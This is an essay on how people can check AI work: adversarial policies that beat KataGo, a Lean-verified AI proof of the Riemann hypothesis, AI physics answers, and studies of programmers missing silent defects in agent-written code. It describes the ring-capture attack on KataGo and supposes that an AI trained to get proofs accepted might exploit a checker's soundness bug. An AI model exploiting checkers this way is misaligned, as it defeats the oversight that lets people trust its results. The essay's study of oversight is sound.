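In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs.

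Memorising the programs' moves doesn't, on its own, explain the data well. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's preferred move, and these improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games no longer matched any sequence on record.

Watching AlphaGo win seems to have taught players little. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found almost no change in the period after the match. Players improved after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero let them explore positions and see how it evaluated the alternatives. A natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) also suggests that access to such programs mattered. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

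Bilalić and colleagues analyzed 11.6 million moves by elite chess players and found that quality rose steadily over four decades, with no clear effect from the neural-network engines of the late 2010s. One likely reason chess had no jump comparable to Go's is that chess players had already been training with strong engines for twenty years, whereas Go players got theirs all at once.

### The Go program that lost to a weak player

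The Go study used KataGo to judge human play, but KataGo had a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its response to any position. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

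The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players. Yet the attacker was weak enough at Go that ordinary amateurs beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so its estimate would have been useless as a check.

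One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without help from a computer. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since repeated the attack against several Go programs.

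More computing time helped KataGo only a little. When it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against the updated KataGo.

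*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that repair and two others more thoroughly. KataGo's network from May 2024 had received much more training on ring positions, but a new attacker still beat it 56% of the time, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. In the second repair, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power, won 81% of games against it at a lower but still superhuman search setting. The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, but ring attacks beat that too.

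The repairs did make attacks harder to develop, and Wang and colleagues think that much more such training might eventually make them impractical. But KataGo kept learning to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which people can easily explain to a novice. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that neither side understands.

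Elo ratings cannot represent this weakness because they give each player a single number, which works only if a player who beats a strong opponent can usually beat weaker ones too. The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, and far above any human's, but amateurs could beat the attacker. KataGo's own rating reflected its average performance in the games it played, which almost never included the dangerous rings. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness. A system can therefore be far better than people on average and still fail in situations that a beginner could handle, and years of ordinary use may not reveal those situations.

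Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite: an attacker in Go can only make legal moves, and Go programs are much further ahead of people than AI systems are in most other fields.

### Why defeat at chess endangered nobody

People have lived with superhuman chess engines for decades, and Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* offers this as a message of hope to people worried about AI. Chess players adapted well, but the game protected them in ways that most work doesn't.

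Even the strongest engine can only choose among legal moves, and people set the rules. They can also change the rules when engines spoil the game. Carlsen now promotes a version of chess that randomises the starting position, which makes memorised engine analysis largely useless, according to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game*. Everyone can also see the result of each game. KataGo's estimate of its own chances was badly wrong, but nobody had to rely on it, because the players could see who had captured the ring of stones.

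Winning gives an engine no power outside the game. It controls no money or machinery, and a player who can't follow its moves can resign and switch it off. KataGo lost some games of Go because of its blind spot, but Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences.

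## Computer-checked proofs and physics calculations

The end of a chess game shows who won, but not whether each move was good. Mathematicians can check every step of an argument with a *formal proof*, which is detailed enough for a computer to test against the rules of logic. They used one to confirm the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day, although none of them could yet explain it. Theoretical physicists now also get correct answers to research problems from AI, but they have no comparable checker.

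### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis is about the *zeta function*, which encodes the prime numbers. For any number s above 1, its value is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. If he was right, mathematicians have the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value, as Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

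People claim proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. This one came from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who released it only as code in *Lean*, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks its 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Alpöge first said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. He later called that figure a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

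Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean had processed all 175,187 files without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The shorter proof passed every check that Rubinstein ran on it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

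A human-written proof of the same hypothesis was harder to check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted on the same day as Alpöge's proof. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months, but that had not settled whether it was right, whereas the 17 million unreadable lines of Alpöge's proof took a day to check. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found by AI models. These reports did not settle the question either. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) doubted that Masullo's proof would hold up but gave little weight to the AI reports, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

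### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every statement is a *type* that specifies what counts as a proof of it. An object proves the statement if it has that type. A small program called the *kernel* checks this by applying a short, fixed list of rules.

Suppose a library already contains a theorem named `square_even`, which states that for every whole number n, if n is even, then n² is even. It also contains `six_even`, a proof that 6 is even. Someone now submits `square_even 6 six_even` as a proof that 6² is even. The kernel works through it from left to right:

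1. `square_even` needs a whole number, and 6 is one. Putting 6 in place of n gives "if 6 is even, then 6² is even".
2. This needs a proof that 6 is even. The kernel looks up the type of `six_even` and finds "6 is even", so it fits.
3. What remains is "6² is even". This matches the submitted statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author had written `eight_even` by mistake, step 2 would have failed and the kernel would have rejected the proof, even though 6² is even.

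People and AI systems write long proofs as short commands, which a part of Lean much larger than the kernel expands into proof objects. Mistakes in that part do little harm, because the kernel checks the finished object, whatever produced it.

Each proof can cite theorems that the kernel has already checked, and those cite earlier ones, down to a few axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof. The Riemann proof builds on Lean's main library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In Sutherland's tests, an independently written kernel called nanoda checked the whole chain, roughly 1.5 million definitions and theorems, in about 28 minutes.

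### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a proof proves the statement in the code, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Eight days before the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He wrote two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it. An error that made a statement trivially true would be more dangerous, because a proof of it would pass every later check without proving the intended theorem.

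The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Lean. In words, for every complex number s, if zeta of s is 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. This time the natural numbers must include 0, because n = 0 gives −2, the first of the zeros that Riemann excluded. The statement also excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but a Lean function must return a value for every input.

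That line relies on Mathlib's definition of zeta, which relies on other definitions. Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it the year before the proof existed, so nobody could have written it to fit the proof.

A submitted archive might still redefine a term somewhere in its 17 million lines. To rule this out, the community put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. They then ran the tool comparator, which the Lean manual recommends for high-risk cases. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off environment and exports it to a file. It then replays the file through the kernel outside that environment and confirms that the proved statement matches the separate one. A second, independently written tool gave the same result.

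Other statements are much harder to check. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He thought the strongest evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's code proved it. The proof is evidence because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so unprovable, but it is weaker evidence than having an expert read the definitions.

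A proof can also rely on an assumption that should have been proved. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that `sorry` can stand in for the proof of any statement. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a hidden `sorry` shows up in the list. The Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One lets mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets them pick an object from any collection that isn't empty, and the third lets them merge objects they have defined as equivalent.

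The remaining risk is that the checker is wrong. Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a flaw that could let the kernel accept a false proof, and an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might exploit another. The community therefore ran several kernels that different people had written in different programming languages. A formal proof based on set theory shows that two of them, con-leche and con-ron, will never accept a false proof. Older versions of these two kernels could not check the Riemann proof because they did not support one construction in it, and a third kernel reached its step limit on five files. Newer versions and a higher limit fixed these problems.

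Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose model helped write the proof. This does not undermine the independence of the check, because the results came from ordinary programs that Claude only operated, and dozens of other people reproduced the same exported proof. Anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can run comparator on the exported file.

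Few AI proofs get this much attention. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers of new results, which its models had produced in an average of three hours each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For many of the papers, nobody had yet run all of Buzzard's tests. Computers could run most of the tests quickly, but someone has to read each statement and compare it with the paper. Mathematicians can do that, but not as fast as the models produce papers.

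A Lean proof may also use a different argument from the paper it accompanies. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean check then supports the theorem but not the written argument that people will read and learn from. Alpöge's proof had no written argument, so it could not have this problem, but any explanation people now write of it will need its own check.

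### What mathematicians understand of the proof

Mathematicians have an outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages. The first limits how far a weighted count of primes can exceed its expected value on certain intervals from Y to Y^(3/2), such as from ten thousand to a million. The second shows that this limit rules out zeros of the zeta function with real part above ½. The third uses a symmetry of the function, whose nontrivial zeros come in pairs with real parts that add up to 1. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second stage rules out, so the only possible real part is ½.

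The second and third stages use familiar methods. The first is the difficult one, and the explanations of it lack detail. Rubinstein wrote his draft guide with help from three AI systems, and it was 265 pages long by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit but doesn't prove the limit, which it reduces to thirteen assumptions without fully proving any of them.

Alpöge does not claim to understand the whole argument either. He guided the early approach but has said that he has little mastery of some of the advanced theory it uses. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and the computer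 scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

The shorter code has not removed the problem. It comes in two editions, and the one meant for reading has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. Mathematicians are trying to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

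Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have published at this point. Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage replied that the alternative was to throw the proof away. He thinks Conrad's complaint belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. He compared Alpöge to someone who has taken a book off a shelf so that everyone can now try to read it. He later agreed with a critic that this comparison understated Alpöge's role.

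AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, will not pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to AlphaGo's 37th move and expects people to remember it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in mathematics. That is fair if "overtaken" means outperformed. For now, mathematicians also do not understand the proof, but they can check it more reliably than they can check most of one another's work.

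### The four colour theorem and surveyable proofs

Philosophers and mathematicians argued over a similar case half a century ago. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 patterns of regions and showed that if any map needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of these patterns. They then used a computer to confirm, for each pattern, that one could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn that colouring into a four-colouring of the original. This contradicts the assumption that the original needs five colours, so no such map exists. The computer work took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

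In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. He said a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read all of it and be convinced. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part. People believed it because they had evidence that the machine and its program worked, the kind of evidence a laboratory experiment gives. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing what "proof" means and letting experiment into mathematics.

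Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martians. A brilliant mathematician named Simon proves many theorems, and his colleagues can follow the proofs. Later, he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone to survey, and the others begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko granted that people have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but he thought both cases replaced argument with an appeal to authority.

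In 1980, Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. In Teller's view, people survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but it would be just as correct if they couldn't, and a computer gives them another way to check. The same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker denied that experiment was new to mathematics. Anyone who relies on a long paper calculation already trusts that the person who did it was careful and that the marks on the page haven't changed.

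Later work on the theorem mostly supports these replies on reliability. In 1997, four mathematicians published a simpler proof with 633 patterns, which still needed a computer. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean, so mathematicians no longer had to trust a program written for that one problem. Human proofs can also be too long for any one reader. The original classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 journal pages, and a commenter on Persiflage's post pointed out that mathematicians accepted it although nobody understands all of it.

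Tymoczko's objection still has defenders. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the Proofs and Prompts essay, believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider himself to know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. This is a demanding standard, since few people have studied the proofs of most theorems they use. But a kernel's check can't give someone the conviction that comes from studying a result themselves.

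Appel and Haken devised the strategy for the four colour proof themselves and could explain why it worked, and the computer went through the cases, which were too numerous for people to check. In the Riemann proof, by contrast, Claude supplied some of the central ideas, so the part that people cannot yet survey includes the reasons the method works.

### AI proofs that people have digested

Even if a result's first proof is hard to survey, mathematicians may later find one that is easier. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini published a nearly complete proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. It took 500 pages, and mathematicians mostly ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants his colleagues to care less about being first and more about this kind of reworking,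 which gives a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

People have already done this with some AI results. One concerns the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, good methods take about n² steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent, and they based many other conclusions about the difficulty of problems on this assumption. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted it by lowering the exponent to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that would save only about 1% of the work, even if each step took no longer than before. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

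Their work is good evidence of understanding, because it is hard to strengthen a proof without knowing which parts limit the result. Repeating a proof line by line would be weaker evidence, since someone could do that without seeing why it works.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song describe a similar division of labour. In November, they posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify its work.

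These authors worked on problems in their own field, whereas few people know all the areas that the Riemann proof combines. But the difference also depends on how much work people have put in so far. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results that Alpöge announced on the same day, two of them with co-authors. The first, on a simplified model of fluid flow, had a readable paper and a Lean proof. The second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, had a paper that made the general strategy clear but still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

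Experts can come to understand a proof after a computer has checked it, but this takes time, and few people have the expertise. If AI systems keep producing results faster than experts can understand them, mathematics will accumulate theorems that people can use without anyone being able to explain why they are true.

### Physics calculations without a checker

Physicists could write some of their calculations in Lean, but many include steps that nobody has made rigorous. For example, physicists often keep the first few terms of a series that has no finite sum. They trust such methods largely because the results have agreed with experiments. Lean can't check a step that has no exact definition, and physicists can't yet test many theoretical predictions by experiment.

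*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI models on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite final answer. The problems were unpublished, so a model could not have memorised the answers. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

Several of those answers had first been marked wrong because they disagreed with the human solutions, which turned out to contain the errors. A disagreement shows only that at least one of the two answers is wrong, so someone has to check the derivations to find out which. If both follow the same route, the reviewer can look for the first line where they differ and judge that step by itself, which is much easier than solving the problem again. A physicist who missed an error for months may see it in minutes once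 someone points to the line.

If the derivations take different routes, physicists can compare the answers in other ways. Suppose two people calculate how much longer a pendulum takes to swing when someone pulls it further to the side. One finds that the time grows by a fraction θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle in radians, and the other finds θ²/8. Both formulas correctly give almost no increase for tiny swings, and both treat left and right alike. For a swing of one radian (about 57 degrees), a computer simulation gives an increase of about 6.6%. The first formula predicts 6.25% and the second 12.5%, so the first is a good approximation. Such tests catch many mistakes, but a wrong answer can pass every test anyone thinks of, and some research problems have no case simple enough to simulate.

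The corrected answers show that human answer keys can contain errors. As models improve, those errors will make up a larger share of the models' apparent mistakes on any test marked against such a key. Suppose a key to 100 problems has four wrong answers, and that the model's own errors are unrelated to them. A model that gets 30 problems wrong will disagree with the key about 33 times and be right in about three of those cases, while a model that gets only two wrong will disagree about six times and be right in about four. Graders who trusted the key would give the better model about 94% instead of the 98% it deserved, and would give a perfect model 96%.

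Re-examining the disagreements corrects errors in the answer key only where the model's answer differs from it, because graders have no particular reason to reopen an answer that matches. If the model and the human solver took the same wrong formula from a textbook, the answer would stay marked as correct. Test designers could reduce this risk by having two physicists solve each problem separately before any model sees it, though this would double the most expensive part of the work.

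With one failure in 50, the model's true success rate on similar calculations could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to nearly 100%. The score covers only final answers, so it does not measure how often the reasoning behind them was sound.

A physicist who gives such a model a new problem has no known answer to compare with its result. She might expect about one answer in fifty to be wrong, but she doesn't know which one, and repeating a calculation that cost $3 could take her a day. A second model could redo it cheaply, though both might make the same mistake. She could also ask the model for every intermediate result and test those she can simulate or compare with known cases. That would find some errors even if she is less skilled than the model, but it would not give her the assurance that a mathematician gets from a kernel.

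## Programmers checking the work of coding agents

Programmers can run the code that a coding agent writes and see what happens, whereas a physicist may have no way to test a model's answer. Programmers usually check code with *tests*, short programs that run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. Even when the code passes, programmers still have to read it or work out which cases the tests left out to provide *effective oversight*, meaning oversight that finds and corrects the errors that matter.

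### Code that passes its checks and is still wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment on this stage of the work. The analysis covered 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers. In each of six short tasks, participants asked a coding agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. Before handing the work over, they had to run a set of hidden checks and get a pass. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

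The researchers controlled what the agent first produced. In two of the six tasks, the code was correct and passed the checks. In two others, it had a *silent defect*, meaning it was wrong but still passed. In the remaining two, it had a *blatant defect*, which made it fail the checks and triggered a comment pointing to the problem. One task, for example, was to merge duplicate class labels such as "HIIT" and "hiit". The blatant version returned the list unchanged. The silent version merged the labels correctly, but its final sorting step treated uppercase and lowercase letters as different again.

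Participants readily spotted the blatant defects, but they fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in the code when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. These ratings tracked changes in one person's behaviour better than differences between people. A manager might therefore learn more by asking a programmer whether they checked the work as carefully as they usually do than by asking whether they are sure.

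### Where the checking broke down

One task was to write a function that adds up what each member of a club owes by counting approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The silent defect made the function ignore refunds too.

Suppose a participant tests the function on a member with an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25. The right answer is $40, and the faulty code also gives $40, so this sensible test can't reveal the defect. If the participant instead enters a charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the member should owe nothing, but the faulty code still gives $40. To fix the defect through testing, the participant has to think of testing refunds, notice that the result is wrong, correct the code and test it again. Reading the code carefully could also reveal the defect.

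The researchers traced how far participants got in all 71 silent-defect tasks.

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

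More than half of the failures involved general checks, such as rerunning the example in the instructions or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a record of their activity would have made their oversight look much better than it was. The researchers also tracked participants' eye movements and heart rates, but neither reliably showed who was checking well.

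In five tasks, participants accepted the code despite having evidence against it. This resembles *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Automation bias also affects doctors and pilots.

The billing defect was the easiest of the six, and 9 of the 12 participants who encountered it fixed it. The hardest was in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. A class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 don't overlap, but the faulty code merged them because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Only 1 of 12 participants fixed this, although their average confidence was 4.08. Because results varied so much between tasks, the overall figure of 39% is a poor guide to how many real defects programmers would catch.

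### Failing to look and being unable to see

The experiment produced evidence that some programmers missed defects because they didn't examine the code that contained them, while others examined that code closely and still didn't recognise that it was wrong.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect, and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. This suggests that participants often failed because they didn't look for long enough. The difference overstates the benefit of looking longer, because anyone who found a defect also needed time to repair it. But successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading and thinking.

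Participants seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. If the drop is real, the likely cause is reduced attention, since people don't lose programming skill during one task. However, the 9.1% figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Participants also fixed about four in ten silent defects whether these came before or after the blatant defect in a round.

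Halfway through the session, participants learned which of their first three solutions had failed. They then fixed 51.4% of silent defects in the second round, up from 27.8% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they aimed more of those checks at specific requirements. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap in the questions. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

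More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Skill may help people recognise errors, decide where to look for them, or both, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

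*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing recognition alone. In the study, 86 Python programmers saw a series of short functions, each with an AI-written *assertion*, a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's result, and had to decide whether each assertion was correct. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, listing each item once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. A plausible-looking assertion stated that the result must be [1, 1], so the right answer would have failed the check.

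Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Half of the assertions were correct by design, so at these rates about 59% of the assertions that participants approved would be correct. Their approval was therefore only weak evidence that an assertion was correct.

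Here the participants had only a few lines to read, and their whole task was to judge them. Some may still have been careless, but failing to look is a less convincing explanation for their errors than it was in the coding tasks. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and programmers might be better or worse at spotting the mistakes of newer models.

### How using AI affects the skill to check it

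If skill helps programmers catch defects, it matters whether they still gain that skill when AI writes the code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years of experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

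The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors) and smallest on questions about reading code. The group without AI probably learned more about debugging because they had to do more of it. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

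The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
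| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher on the quiz. But the groups were very small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener or quicker learners. Participants who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, which suggests that scores depended more on how much people thought about the code than on whether they typed it themselves.

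Other trials support the idea that the effect depends on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help made people perform worse when they later worked without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

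Shen and Tamkin measured learning over about an hour, so their result is about programmers failing to gain a skill, rather than losing one they already had. They studied a chat assistant, and expect the effect to be larger with agents, which require less participation from the programmer.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code and the others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent built games that met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Agent users who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

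Students who knew little about web programming handed in code just as accurate as their more knowledgeable peers' when both used the agent, but they understood it less well. An employer or teacher who saw only the finished code could not have told the two groups apart. Among students who used the chatbot, scores on the initial task still reflected background knowledge.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller difference. In its experiment, 35 participants wrote one short piece of code themselves and produced another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished the search 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Each task involved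 a single function, and people might lose track of a large system much more easily.

### Reviewing agent code at work

Most of these experiments used students or programmers of middling skill, who had little to lose if they missed an error. Experienced developers working in their own field may be more careful. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers use agents on tasks of their own choosing. The nine who were working within their expertise all carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code, though they watched the agents' decisions and the program's output closely. The developers knew researchers were observing them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

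*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports less reassuring findings from interviews with 17 developers. One approved every line, but others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the agent's summary, or judged its plan instead of its code. Several trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This developer might still have missed an error that a Go expert would see at once. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when agents handled smaller tasks.

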